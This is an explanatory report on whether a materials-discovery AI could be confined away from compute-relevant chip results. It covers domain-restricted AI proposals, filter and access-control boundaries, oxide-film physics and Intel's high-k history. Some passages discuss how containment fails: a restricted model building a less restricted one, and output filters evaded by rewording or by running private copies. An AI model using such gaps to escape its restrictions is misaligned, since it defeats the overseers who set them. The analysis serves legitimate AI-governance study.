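# Separating chip-relevant results from general physics and materials science

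## What keeping a materials AI away from chips would mean

A materials AI is any AI system that predicts, proposes or makes materials and devices. The simplest kind takes a chemical formula and estimates one property, such as electrical conductivity. The most elaborate is a language model that plans experiments and instructs laboratory robots. Some people who worry about advanced AI have proposed confining powerful systems to technical fields like materials science, where they would have less opportunity to do harm. But computer chips are made of materials, and better chips make every AI system cheaper to build and run.

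Suppose a laboratory wants silicon solar cells that lose less of the energy they collect, and asks its materials AI for a better coating. The system proposes an oxide film a few billionths of a metre thick. Robots make the film and confirm that it insulates well and leaves very few faulty bonds where it meets the silicon, as the solar engineers wanted. The film also holds a lot of charge for its thickness, which is of little use to the solar engineers but useful to a chip maker. Although neither the request nor the answer mentions transistors, the three properties together make the film a candidate for a transistor's insulating layer.

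The film is a compute-relevant result, meaning a finding that would help make AI chips faster, cheaper, more efficient or more numerous. Could any boundary stop a materials AI from producing such results while leaving it useful for solar cells, batteries, catalysts and sensors?

### The physics that solar cells and transistors share

A semiconductor is a material, usually silicon, that conducts electricity poorly when pure. Engineers can adjust its conductivity over an enormous range by doping it, which means adding a small number of foreign atoms. A phosphorus atom supplies one more electron than the silicon crystal needs, and a boron atom supplies one fewer.

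The band gap is the energy an electron needs to become free to conduct. Insulators have a large gap and metals have none. Silicon's gap is about 1.1 electronvolts. A particle of visible light carries more energy than that, so sunlight can free electrons in silicon, and a solar cell collects them. The gap is also wide enough that heat alone frees few electrons at room temperature, so a silicon transistor can be switched off properly.

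A transistor is a switch. Its gate is an electrode that sits above a strip of silicon, with a thin insulator in between. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the silicon below and opens a path for current, and the path closes when the voltage goes away. How much charge the gate can draw depends on the insulator's thickness and on its dielectric constant, which measures how strongly the insulator responds to an electric field. For each volt on the gate, the charge per unit of area is

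C = κε₀ / t

where κ is the dielectric constant, t the thickness and ε₀ a constant of nature. To get more charge, an engineer can thin the layer or find a material with a higher κ. Thinning stops working at around a nanometre (a billionth of a metre), because electrons then leak straight through. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a κ of 3.9. A film with a κ of 20 can be about five times as thick, and so far less leaky, and hold the same charge.

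Interface defects also affect both solar cells and transistors. Atoms at a crystal's surface have fewer neighbours to bond with, and the broken bonds trap charge. In a solar cell, an electron freed by sunlight falls into one of these traps and loses its energy as heat. In a transistor, the trapped charge shifts the voltage at which the device turns on and reduces the current. A treatment that repairs the bonds removes these traps, so it improves both devices.

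None of this is enough to build a chip. Making a working processor from a good film also takes process know-how, meaning the tuned steps, tolerances and sequences that turn a known material into chips at high yield, so that a large share of them work.

### What the proposals for restricted AI were meant to prevent

A domain-restricted AI is a system that its builders limit to one field of knowledge so that it lacks what it would need to be dangerous. Evan Hubinger described one version, "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a model, to check that it considers nothing else. Hubinger wants to keep the model from learning about people because a system with no model of human behaviour would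 be much worse at tricking its operators. Hubinger concedes that restricting what the model considers does not quite suffice on its own, since a model that considers only science could still build another model that considers more. Solving problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology might bring economic gains large enough to make up for everything such a system could not do.

Drexler (2015) proposes a more mechanical scheme in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the size of the most compact specification of a system. Developers start with an AI that can already improve other AI systems and have it make the smallest system that still learns as well as a general learner should. Facts take up a lot of room, so shrinking the system removes them and leaves the ability to learn.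 Drexler's precedent is infants, who start with no vocabulary and can learn any language. Developers then teach each copy of this learner one speciality, using material they have measured and audited, a practice Drexler calls "knowledge metering". Afterwards, they can shrink each specialist again so that it no longer learns. They can also restart it from the same saved state before every task, so that nothing accumulates, and restrict its answers to a fixed technical format such as equations or engineering specifications.

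Neither Hubinger nor Drexler excludes chip design. Hubinger's sandbox includes engineering, and Drexler lists "computer architects" among the narrow specialists worth having, next to theorem provers and designers of hypersonic aircraft. This follows from their shared fear of an AI that forms plans about the world and carries them out, against its operators if need be. By that standard, an AI that is superb at designing chips but knows nothing about language or politics is fairly safe.

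A materials AI is less safe by another measure, because even with no information about machine learning it can make AI systems elsewhere more capable by improving chips, including systems under no restrictions. Training or running a large AI model takes an immense number of multiplications and additions. A chip that performs more of them per second, per dollar or per unit of electricity lets a developer train a larger model, or run more copies of it, on the same budget and with much the same methods. Hubinger warns that technology from a STEM AI could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned, that is, to pursue the aims its makers intend. Hubinger doesn't name a particular technology, but chips are the obvious candidate because so few steps separate a better chip from a more capable model.

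Drexler's report explains when withholding knowledge from an AI works. It works for knowledge the system can't infer, such as vocabulary. Words are historical accidents, so a system can't derive a Chinese dictionary by reasoning about grammar, and it will lack one for as long as its developers control what it receives. Other knowledge follows from what the system already has. Drexler admits that the reach of such inference is sometimes very hard to judge, and that a stream of tasks can itself carry information about seemingly unrelated matters. A materials AI needs the laws and constants of physics to be useful, and from those a good simulation can estimate the dielectric constant of an oxide that nobody has ever made. Process know-how seems more like vocabulary. Engineers largely discover by trial which sequence of gases and temperatures gives a high yield on a particular machine, and this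 would be hard to derive from first principles. If this is right, developers have some hope of keeping process recipes out of a materials AI, but little hope of keeping it from working out the properties of chip materials.

### Programmes that want both from one machine

The programmes that governments and companies now fund do the opposite. FORUM-AI, which began in 2026, is one example. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California leads the four-year, $10 million project, working with two other US national laboratories (Oak Ridge and Argonne), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ohio State University. The planned system would propose compositions, test hundreds of hypotheses in parallel by simulation on supercomputers, and then send a property target to the A-Lab, a robotic facility that makes inorganic powders. It would then analyse the results and plan the next round.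 Berkeley Lab says the aim is to speed up the discovery of materials for "batteries, semiconductors, and other energy technologies".

In an energy programme, "semiconductor" may well mean the light-absorbing layer of a solar cell. Anubhav Jain, who leads the project, gives an example question about the band gaps of silicon and cadmium telluride, the second of which is a solar-cell material. He also lists semiconductors and interfaces among the subjects the team might extend the tool to later. So FORUM-AI is evidence that one system can cover both kinds of material, but not that anyone has yet used it for AI chips.

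FORUM-AI supports the Genesis Mission, a national programme that a US presidential order set up in November 2025 to link the country's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets out 26 goals for the programme, which Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) dates to February 2026. One goal is microelectronics, including "ultra-efficient semiconductors for AI computing", and the department wants AI to speed up the materials and manufacturing research behind them. Another is to design materials to order, which the department expects to benefit batteries and energy systems, among other things. A third is a network of AI-driven laboratories, which the department expects to produce new materials and molecules for both energy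 and next-generation computing.

Companies and other governments also group chips with other uses of new materials. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, announced that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would set up an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, with robots that make and examine hundreds of materials a day. They listed better batteries, solar cells and computer chips in a single sentence as possible benefits of new materials. In Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors* (2026), the National University of Singapore and the University of Toronto have set up a Materials Data Foundry for next-generation chips and clean hydrogen. The Singapore case is more troubling for anyone who hopes that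 process know-how will stay out of reach, because the foundry's robots are to run thousands of rapid experiments to find recipes for mass production, and engineers acquire know-how through this kind of trial and error.

A list of aims is weak evidence that battery and chip research are inseparable, because an organisation that wants funding has reason to name every industry it might help. Shared equipment is better evidence. Argonne National Laboratory's *Inside Argonne’s push toward autonomous scientific discovery* describes a room near Chicago called RAPID-200, where a robot arm on a motorised rail is used for work on energy storage, quantum and microelectronics. The data overlap as well. The Materials Project, an open database of computed properties on which FORUM-AI will draw, serves people looking for more efficient solar cells and people looking for faster transistors (Berkeley Lab,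 2023), and users can look up a band gap without saying what it is for.

A restriction can also be too broad, because much of electronics has nothing to do with AI chips. Another Argonne robot, Polybot, works on a class of polymers that conduct both ions and electrons. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne-led AI "Adviser" Accelerates Robotic Design of Advanced Electronic Materials* lists wearable electronics and energy storage as promising uses for them. A rule against "electronic materials" would block research on these polymers with no benefit.

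### Where a boundary could go

Someone who wants to keep a materials AI away from chips can restrict what it learns, what it answers, or who receives its answers.

Developers can limit what the AI learns with a training-data filter, which removes chosen material before or during training. The knowledge the filter is meant to remove is called the forget domain, and the knowledge it is meant to leave intact is the retain domain. Researchers have tried this with medicine and with viral proteins. For chips, the developer might drop every paper on transistors and keep the papers on solar cells. But many current systems do not begin empty, as Drexler's learners would. The DeepMind laboratory is to run on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so its developers would have to take chip knowledge out of a model that already has it. A system like FORUM-AI also does not depend on knowledge stored in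 the model. Jain's team wants it to look up some properties in a verified database, to avoid invented answers, and to calculate others with standard simulation software. A training-data filter would not affect either tool. For the restriction to work, the developers would also have to restrict the database and the software, which battery and solar researchers use too.

An output filter checks a model's questions or answers and blocks some of them. Its advantage is that it leaves the underlying model intact. However, it has to recognise a compute-relevant result from the text alone, and in the case of the solar coating, the only clue in the request or the reply is a list of physical properties. The filter also works only while the developer controls the machine. The FORUM-AI partners intend to build an open-source platform and plan to distil large models into small ones that fit on a laptop.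 Anyone who runs a private copy can leave the filter out.

The remaining option is to let the system produce any result and control who receives it. A laboratory could give full results only to approved users, and export law already works on something like this principle for chip technology. A draft treaty goes further and would restrict certain chip research itself, whoever carries it out. Controlling recipients does not require altering the model, but a lawyer or an official, instead of a software filter, would still have to decide which results are compute-relevant and therefore controlled.

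Three measures allow a comparison between boundaries as different as these. One is the miss rate, the share of all compute-relevant results that the boundary fails to block. A low miss rate means little by itself, since a developer can bring it to zero by switching the system off.

The second measure is therefore the loss to legitimate science, which has two parts. The first is false alarms, which are harmless results that the boundary blocks. The Polybot polymers would be one example. Better filters can reduce false alarms. The second part is results that are blocked correctly but also have legitimate uses. A filter that stops the film in the solar-cell example is working as intended, because the film would help a chip maker, but solar engineers lose it too. Greater accuracy can't remove this loss, which depends on how many useful results serve both the chip and solar industries.

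The last measure is how long the boundary lasts. A user may get past an output filter within an afternoon by rewording a request. A gap in training data may last until somebody trains the model further on the missing papers, or until the model infers the missing facts from related ones. A control on who receives a result stops working when another laboratory publishes the same result. The boundary can also fail years later, if chip makers change their designs and a result that was harmless when it was let through becomes compute-relevant.

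### Four test results

Discussing "chip-relevant knowledge" only in general terms hides most of the difficulty, so it helps to test every boundary on the same few results. A materials AI might plausibly return any of the four below.

| Test result | Use outside chips | Use in AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| An insulator with a high dielectric constant | Capacitors, sensors | Insulating layer under the gate; memory cells |
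| A treatment that removes defects from a silicon surface | Solar cells, light detectors | Cleaner silicon under the gate |
| A solid battery electrolyte | Batteries | Little direct use |
| A tuned recipe for an advanced transistor's gate | Almost none | Direct |

The insulator is on the list because its value to a chip maker shows in κ, which a property predictor returns for any oxide, whatever the user's purpose. A boundary that blocks this result would have to hide κ, or the material, from everyone.

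The surface treatment repairs broken bonds on silicon, and the chemistry is the same on a solar cell as beneath a transistor gate. The two industries also share methods, such as atomic layer deposition, which grows a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time. A solar researcher can describe the whole result truthfully without mentioning chips, so this case tests whether a boundary relies on the stated purpose of the work.

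An electrolyte is the part of a battery that lets ions through and blocks electrons. In most lithium batteries it is a flammable liquid, so a good solid one would be valuable, but it would do little for AI chips directly. Solid electrolytes are included to catch false alarms, and they are a fair test because a crude filter could easily mistake this research for chip work. Like transistor research, it deals with thin films, interfaces, band gaps and defects.

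The gate recipe, by contrast, is process know-how for a device that only chip makers produce, so blocking it would take almost nothing from the other sciences. A boundary that lets the recipe through fails the easiest test. One that blocks the recipe and allows the electrolyte usefully separates chip manufacturing from battery research, but the solar engineers' film belongs to neither. The film combines the insulator and the surface treatment, the two results for which any boundary must either let through chip-relevant work or block work that other sciences use.

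## One oxide film used in chips, solar cells, batteries, catalysts and sensors

The film in the opening example is imaginary, but aluminium oxide (alumina) comes close. It insulates well and repairs broken bonds on a silicon surface. According to ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's annual technology roadmap, manufacturers have always used it on the rear of PERC cells, a design that entered mass production in 2013. They also use it on the front of TOPCon cells, which overtook PERC in 2024, so most new solar panels contain it. Hafnium oxide, which has a higher dielectric constant, has insulated the transistor gates in Intel's processors since 2007.

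Other industries also use both oxides, so they offer a way to check how much of what one industry learns about a film helps another. Perhaps only the basic properties carry over, and chip makers have to learn everything else in their own factories. If so, a materials AI with thorough knowledge of the film would help chip makers less than the shared physics suggests.

### Growing a film one layer at a time

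Engineers usually grow both films by atomic layer deposition, which exposes a surface to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts only with what the other has left behind. For alumina, the gases are water vapour and trimethylaluminium, a molecule with one aluminium atom and three methyl groups (CH₃). The cycle starts from hydroxyl groups (OH), which most surfaces carry after spending time in air.

1. Trimethylaluminium enters the chamber. Where a molecule meets a hydroxyl group, one of its methyl groups leaves with the hydrogen as methane, and the aluminium bonds to the oxygen. Once all the hydroxyl groups have reacted, the surface is covered in methyl groups and the reaction stops.
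2. An inert gas sweeps out the methane and any unused trimethylaluminium.
3. Water vapour enters. It replaces the methyl groups with new hydroxyl groups and releases more methane.
4. The inert gas sweeps the chamber again, and the surface is ready for another round.

The overall reaction is

2 Al(CH₃)₃ + 3 H₂O → Al₂O₃ + 6 CH₄

Each reaction stops by itself, so the number of cycles sets the thickness. Lorenz, Schube and colleagues (2025) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany measured 0.13 nanometres of alumina per cycle in *Project “BUSSARD”*, so a 4-nanometre film takes about 31 cycles. To make hafnium oxide, engineers replace the aluminium compound with a hafnium one.

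The method works on many materials besides flat wafers. *Suppressing the Photocatalytic Activity of TiO2 Nanoparticles by Extremely Thin Al2O3 Films* lists nanoparticles, fibres, polymers and graphene among the materials researchers have coated with alumina this way. *Characterizing Bacterial Cellulose Produced by Komagataeibacter sucrofermentans H-110 on Molasses Medium* reports coating cellulose grown by bacteria this way to make a material that takes up fluoride.

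Atomic layer deposition also began outside the chip industry. V. B. Aleskovskii introduced the concept in a 1952 doctoral thesis, according to *New development of atomic layer deposition*. Tuomo Suntola and others later developed it into an industrial process, which manufacturers first used for flat-panel displays.

### What the film does in five devices

**Transistor gate.** Here the film is the insulator under the gate. Chip engineers compare such insulators by their equivalent oxide thickness, which is the thickness of silicon dioxide that would hold the same charge:

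equivalent oxide thickness = film thickness × 3.9 / κ

A film of thickness t gives the gate as much control over the silicon as a silicon dioxide film of thickness t × 3.9 / κ, where 3.9 is silicon dioxide's dielectric constant and κ is the new material's. For 3 nm of hafnium oxide with a κ of 20, the equivalent thickness is 3 × 3.9 / 20, or about 0.59 nm, but electrons still have to tunnel through the full 3 nm to leak through the film.

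A κ of 20 is a good result for hafnium oxide in gates, for which *Silicon diffusion control in atomic-layer-deposited Al2O3/La2O3/Al2O3 gate stacks* gives a range of about 13 to 20. At 13, the same film has an equivalent thickness of 0.90 nm. A working gate also needs a little silicon dioxide under the hafnium oxide to keep the transistor reliable and let current flow easily. Clark (2014), in *Emerging Applications for High K Materials in VLSI Technology*, puts this lower layer at roughly 0.6 to 1.0 nm and the hafnium oxide layer at 1.5 to 2.0 nm. The equivalent thicknesses of the two layers add together, and with a κ of 20 the hafnium oxide contributes less than 0.4 nm, so most of the total comes from the silicon dioxide.

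*Passivation mechanism of thermal atomic layer-deposited Al2O3 films on silicon* describes two ways that alumina prevents charge loss at the silicon surface of a solar cell. It repairs broken bonds (chemical passivation), and it holds a permanent negative charge that keeps electrons away from the traps that remain on the rear of the cell (field-effect passivation). An alumina layer can be made at less than 300 °C. Silicon dioxide could also protect the surface, but growing a good layer takes more than 900 °C, which can damage the silicon.

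**Battery cathode.** Nickel-rich cathodes (positive electrodes) store a lot of energy, but they react with the liquid electrolyte and lose capacity as the battery ages. In *Advancing Lithium-Ion Batteries’ Electrochemical Performance*, Ahangari, Xia and colleagues (2024) coated a nickel-rich cathode powder with 2 nm of alumina. After 150 charges to 4.5 volts, the coated material kept 74.92% of its capacity and the bare material 63.64%. The coating has to be thick enough to protect the cathode and thin enough for lithium ions to pass. *Atomic Layer Deposition of Alumina-Coated Thin-Film Cathodes for Lithium Microbatteries* reports that on a lithium cobalt oxide cathode at 4.5 volts, 1 nm did not help but 2 or 3 nm did.

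**Catalysts.** Many catalysts are metal particles a few nanometres wide. In use they drift together and merge, which leaves less surface for the reaction. *Scalable neutral H2O2 electrosynthesis by platinum diphosphide nanocrystals* reports that an uncoated catalyst lost about 60% of its activity within 60 hours, and describes depositing alumina over the particles to hold them in place. *Activation of atom-precise clusters for catalysis* reports that gold clusters coated with 20 cycles of alumina averaged 1.8 nm across after heating to 250 °C and only 2.4 nm after heating to 650 °C. The coating process can also cause a little merging. In *Elucidating the Roles of Amorphous Alumina Overcoat in Palladium-Catalyzed Selective Hydrogenation*, palladium particles grew slightly during deposition, probably because trimethylaluminium reacts so strongly.

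In an ion-sensing transistor, a liquid touches the oxide insulator directly, in place of a metal gate. Hydroxyl groups on the oxide gain or lose hydrogen ions as the acidity changes. The resulting charge acts like a change in gate voltage of up to about 59 millivolts per unit of pH at room temperature, so the current through the transistor indicates the acidity. The sensor needs a good gate insulator. A better sensor would do nothing for AI, but a filter that blocked everything about transistors would also block research on these sensors.

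### One test for transistors and solar cells

The battery and the catalyst use alumina as a barrier, and its electrical quality hardly matters in either. Solar cells and transistors, by contrast, both depend on the density of interface defects and on the fixed charge, which is charge permanently locked into the film.

Researchers measure both with a simple capacitor. They put the film between silicon and a metal electrode, vary the voltage and record the capacitance. Fixed charge moves the whole curve sideways, because the electrode has to cancel that charge first. Interface defects make the curve less steep, because they fill and empty as the voltage changes. The size of the sideways shift gives the number of fixed charges per unit of area:

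Q = C (W − V) / (qA)

C is the capacitance of the film, A is its area and q is the charge of one electron. V is the voltage at which the electric field in the silicon is zero. W is what that voltage would be with no fixed charge, and it depends on the choice of metal.

Hsu, Cho and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Si Passivation and PERC Solar Cell Efficiency*, ran this test on 18 nm alumina films meant for the rear of solar cells. Their samples had the same sequence of layers as a transistor gate. They compared heat treatments in oxygen, in a mixture of hydrogen and nitrogen, and in one followed by the other. On matching wafers, they also measured how long a freed electron survives before a defect traps it.

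| Heat treatment | Fixed negative charges per cm² | Interface defects per cm² per electronvolt | Electron lifetime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 10¹² | Over 10¹³ | Under 100 |
| Oxygen | 3.9 × 10¹² | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 818 |
| Hydrogen and nitrogen | About 10¹² | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 934 |
| Oxygen, then hydrogen and nitrogen | 2.4 × 10¹² | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 1,098 |

Oxygen alone produced the most fixed charge of the three treatments, but it also left the most defects and the shortest electron lifetime. The combined treatment raised the efficiency of finished cells from 21.61% with the standard industrial process to 21.97%.

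A transistor designer could use the same table, since low defect density helps a gate as well as a solar cell. *Study of Direct-Contact HfO2/Si Interfaces* attributes silicon dioxide's long use in transistors to its few defects and low fixed charge. Intel's engineers also used simple capacitors to screen new insulators. They charged and discharged each capacitor repeatedly and checked whether the relationship between capacitance and voltage drifted (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007, *The High-k Solution*).

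A fixed charge of 2.4 × 10¹² negative charges per square centimetre benefits the solar cell, but in a transistor gate with an equivalent thickness of 1 nm, it could shift the voltage at which the transistor turns on by as much as 0.11 volts. Clark's rule of thumb is that a chip's supply voltage is about three times the turn-on voltage, so in a 1-volt chip the shift would be about a third of the turn-on voltage. Solar research that reports a high fixed charge is therefore also useful to chip designers, who need to avoid the charge or correct for it by choosing a different gate metal. Some electronics researchers want the charge, however. *A fabrication guide for planar silicon quantum dot heterostructures* (2017) describes using it to form quantum dots, tiny regions of silicon that confine electrons.

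### What a chip factory needs and a solar factory does not

Clark says chip makers typically allow the thickness of a gate insulator under 2 nm to vary by less than 1% (one standard deviation) across a wafer 300 mm wide. That is less than 0.02 nm, under a tenth of the width of a silicon atom, and is possible only as an average over many atoms. Lorenz and colleagues found a variation of just under 2.5% on solar wafers about half as wide, and called it "more than acceptable for our needs". The two percentages may not measure the spread in the same way, but the battery result shows the difference in standards more clearly. Ahangari and colleagues ran three cycles and got a film six to seven times thicker than they expected, probably because their short purges let the two gases mix. The battery still improved, but a gate insulator that far from its intended thickness would be a failure in a chip.

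Heat causes different problems for solar manufacturers and chip makers. Solar manufacturers print metal contacts onto the cell and then fire them, at a peak of 850 °C in the work of Hsu and colleagues. Lorenz and colleagues found that 6 nm of alumina formed bubbles during firing and that 2 nm protected the silicon less well, so they settled on 4 nm. Chip makers heat the silicon to repair the damage from implanting dopant atoms. This heat can drive atoms from the metal gate into the insulator beneath, so they must find metals that tolerate it or deposit the gate afterwards. The finding that 4 nm of alumina survives firing in a solar cell doesn't help them do either.

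Solar cells also tolerate impurities better than chips do. *Upgraded metallurgical-grade* silicon is cheaper and less pure than the silicon the solar industry normally uses. In *Production of Upgraded Metallurgical Grade (UMG) silicon* (2026), researchers passivated wafers of it with alumina and silicon nitride, and estimated from measurements on them that cells could exceed 22% efficiency. Chip makers start with much purer silicon and work in cleanrooms, because stray metal atoms or a speck of dust can ruin a transistor.

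A film also has to fit with the manufacturing steps before and after it. On a PERC cell, silicon nitride covers the alumina, and a laser opens holes 0.04 millimetres wide through both so that the printed metal can reach the silicon. In a modern processor, the insulator has to wrap evenly around thin upright fins of silicon, with silicon dioxide beneath it and a carefully chosen metal on top. A chip maker who changes the insulator may therefore have to change the metal and the order of the steps, which can take a long time, as it did for Intel with hafnium oxide.

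### Eleven years from research to production

By the mid-1990s, Intel and other large chip makers could see that silicon dioxide layers would soon be too thin to work. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) puts Intel's internal research on replacements between about 1996 and 2003. Intel's engineers tried the oxides of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum, along with compounds of hafnium and zirconium that also contain silicon. Other companies were also searching, and from 1997 an industry-funded centre brought in researchers from 14 universities, who tested hundreds of combinations of insulator and gate material.

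For the first two years, all of Intel's candidate insulators did badly because charge collected where the insulator met the electrode. The cause turned out to be the engineers' two deposition methods, which left gaps and pockets in the films that were too small to matter in most products but large enough to trap charge. When the engineers switched to atomic layer deposition, films based on hafnium and zirconium became much more stable.

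Next they built transistors, which were worse than the old ones because they took too much voltage to turn on and current moved through them slowly. Part of the reason is that charges inside a high-κ insulator shift easily in an electric field. This gives the material its high κ, but it also makes the charges vibrate easily, and the vibrations deflect electrons in the silicon. Calculations by Intel and others suggested that a gate with a much higher density of electrons would screen out the vibrations. Gates were then made of silicon, and metal can hold hundreds of times more electrons. Experiments confirmed the prediction, and metal gates also fixed the voltage problem. But a processor contains two complementary types of transistor, and each needed its own metal. Bohr and colleagues would not say which metals they chose.

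Intel built its first good transistors with both new materials in mid-2003, but production began more than four years later. Engineers first had to shrink the transistors, put both types on one wafer, and raise the share of chips that worked. They also chose to add the metal gate after the hottest manufacturing steps, an order that many competitors thought too difficult. Intel committed to the design in late 2004, had a working memory chip with more than a billion transistors in January 2006, and launched its first processors with hafnium insulators in November 2007. Leakage through the gate fell by more than a factor of ten.

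Intel's whole effort took about eleven years. Memory chips adopted high-κ insulators sooner, and Clark dates their first production use to between 2001 and 2003. Each cell in a computer's main memory stores data as charge on a capacitor, which is a simpler device than a transistor. AI chips depend on this kind of memory as well as on processors, so the delay for some compute-relevant materials may be much shorter than Intel's.

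### Where a result becomes specific to chips

These cases suggest that results about a material are general and become specific to chips only when somebody turns them into process know-how. If this is right, developers could let a materials AI discuss materials freely and withhold only the manufacturing recipes.

According to Bohr and colleagues, university and company researchers around the world had settled on hafnium-based insulators by 2003. Intel needed four more years to produce chips with them, and IBM and its partners were still promising their first such chips for 2009. Knowing the right material was not enough, but difficulty doesn't explain every delay. Texas Instruments, for example, expected the technology to suit its high-volume, low-power products only in the following generation of chips.

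However, process knowledge isn't always specific to chips. Atomic layer deposition came to processors from outside the industry and solved a problem that had delayed Intel for two years. Knowledge of alumina has also moved from solar cells into electronics. *Reduction in Dark Current in Photodiodes* reports that over two decades alumina went from a niche solar technique to an established way to treat silicon surfaces, and makers of light detectors now use it. Researchers can use patent citations to count such borrowing more broadly.

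The metal gate is the best counter-example, because it breaks the rule in the direction that matters for safety. Researchers predicted from theory and simulation that a dense supply of electrons in the gate would screen out the insulator's vibrations, and experiments later confirmed it. This finding is physics rather than process know-how, yet it has almost no use outside transistors. A materials AI with good simulation tools and no manufacturing data could in principle have made the same prediction. Clark also describes a newer case, in which mixtures of hafnium and zirconium oxide turned out to be ferroelectric, meaning that they stay electrically polarised after the voltage is removed. This is a material property, but the uses Clark gives for it are in logic and memory.

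The rule therefore needs correcting, because withholding manufacturing recipes would not keep a model from calculating some chip-specific knowledge. Some facts about how a transistor works are specific to chips long before anyone writes a recipe.

The four test results fall at different points between general materials science and process know-how. The solid battery electrolyte is a general result that doesn't lead to a chip recipe. *LiNi0.5Mn1.5O4 Cathode Microstructure for All-Solid-State Batteries* describes using atomic layer deposition to put alumina between a cathode and a solid electrolyte. After 40 charges, alumina deposited in five cycles had preserved 62.1% of the capacity, compared with 53.7% for two cycles. A filter that looked for atomic layer deposition, oxide films and interfaces would wrongly flag this paper as chip-relevant.

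Scavenging is a real example of the tuned gate recipe. A reactive metal above the insulator draws oxygen out of the silicon dioxide underneath, which makes that layer thinner. *Ultimate Scaling of High-κ Gate Dielectrics* compares this with finding a material with a higher κ. Raising κ from 20 to 30 in a 2 nm film reduces the equivalent thickness by 0.13 nm, while removing 0.3 nm of the silicon dioxide reduces it by the full 0.3 nm, so at this scale a recipe can help a chip maker more than a better material.

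The high-κ insulator is a general result, but it can still help a chip maker. If a materials AI had picked out hafnium oxide in 1996, Intel would have avoided some dead ends, but it would still have had to work out the smooth film, the two metals and the order of manufacture. Choosing the insulator took up only part of Intel's research phase of about seven years, so the AI would probably have saved a few years at most. A maker of memory chips might have gained more, because a capacitor needs less additional work.

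The surface treatment falls in between. The combined heat treatment developed by Hsu and colleagues is a recipe in which the order matters. If hydrogen comes first and oxygen second, electrons survive only about as long as they do after oxygen alone. Copying the recipe exactly would ruin an advanced transistor, because it leaves about 4 nm of silicon oxide under the alumina, while the entire gate insulator in the first hafnium transistors had an equivalent thickness of about 1 nm. A chip maker could use the chemistry behind the recipe, in which hydrogen repairs broken bonds and oxygen added afterwards may undo that repair. A filter for chip recipes need not block either the solar recipe or the explanation of why it works.

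## How much knowledge has passed between chips, solar cells and batteries

A chip maker could learn something from the heat treatment that Hsu and colleagues developed for solar cells. It is a historical question whether chip makers do learn much from work on solar cells or batteries. If most knowledge has passed from chips to energy technologies, an AI that works on solar cells or batteries may add little to computing, and a filter on it would prevent little progress there.

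### Silicon's shared history

Crude silicon is about 98 or 99% pure, which is far too dirty for a transistor. In the 1950s, Siemens and other electronics companies developed a way of purifying it that most producers still use. Crude silicon reacts with hydrogen chloride to form trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at about 32 °C:

Si + 3 HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

Producers distil the liquid to remove impurities, then pass its vapour, mixed with hydrogen, over hot silicon rods. The reaction runs in reverse there, and pure silicon builds up on the rods.

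Chip makers want silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. A solar cell can work with about one in a million, though makers of the newest cells buy purer silicon than that. For decades the solar industry was too small to need its own supply, so it bought chip makers' rejected and leftover silicon. Solar demand overtook chip demand in the mid-2000s, and solar cells now use most of the world's purified silicon.

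Both industries grow single crystals from this silicon by the Czochralski method. They dip a small seed crystal into molten silicon and draw it slowly upwards, so that more silicon freezes onto it in the same orientation. Jan Czochralski, a metallurgist, devised the method in 1916 to study how fast metals crystallise. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, adapted it for transistors around 1950. Chip-making did benefit from general materials research in this case, but that research was on metals and was done long before anyone made a silicon solar cell.

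The contacts on TOPCon cells, today's most common solar cells, came from transistor research. Metal touching bare silicon creates defects that trap charge. To avoid this, manufacturers cover the silicon with one or two nanometres of silicon dioxide, then a layer of heavily doped polysilicon (silicon made of many small crystals), and put the metal on top. The oxide repairs broken bonds and is thin enough for electrons to tunnel through, while the doped layer lets one kind of charge pass and holds back the other. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, engineers studied almost the same stack in a type of transistor that amplifies current. They found that a thin oxide under the polysilicon kept the wrong kind of charge from escaping, which increased amplification. Solar researchers tried related contacts in the 1980s, but Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems introduced the TOPCon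 design only in 2013.

### What solar power owes to electronics

Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, searched papers and patents to find which industry first sold or widely used each of 81 innovations that have affected the cost of silicon solar power since 1970. Several important ones came from the semiconductor industry, including Czochralski growth, furnaces for doping wafers in a tube of hot gas, and a plasma method of depositing thin films. Solar companies took screen printing, which puts the metal contacts on a cell, from makers of electronic circuits.

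Solar companies usually had to adapt what they borrowed. For example, most of the silver pastes that circuit makers printed with in the 1970s and 1980s did not suit a silicon surface, so solar researchers developed new ones. Other innovations, such as cutting cells in half, began in the solar industry.

Kavlak and colleagues estimated that wire sawing, which slices silicon blocks into wafers with less waste than older saws, cut the cost of a solar module from about $29 to $24 per watt around 1980, in 2015 dollars. Diaz Anadon and Wuestemeyer (2014), in *Technology Spillovers in Solar Photovoltaics*, examined 34 breakthroughs that made solar power cheaper and traced at least seven, including wire sawing and screen printing, to other sectors. In early calculations, they attributed 15–25% of the fall in cost over about 40 years to these borrowed technologies.

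Other sectors contributed substantially to the fall in solar costs, but most of the fall came from solar research, larger factories and cheaper supplies. Not all of those other sectors made chips. However, a count of cost reductions starts from a solar cell that already existed, and the purified silicon and the physics behind that cell came largely from work on transistors.

### Knowledge that went the other way

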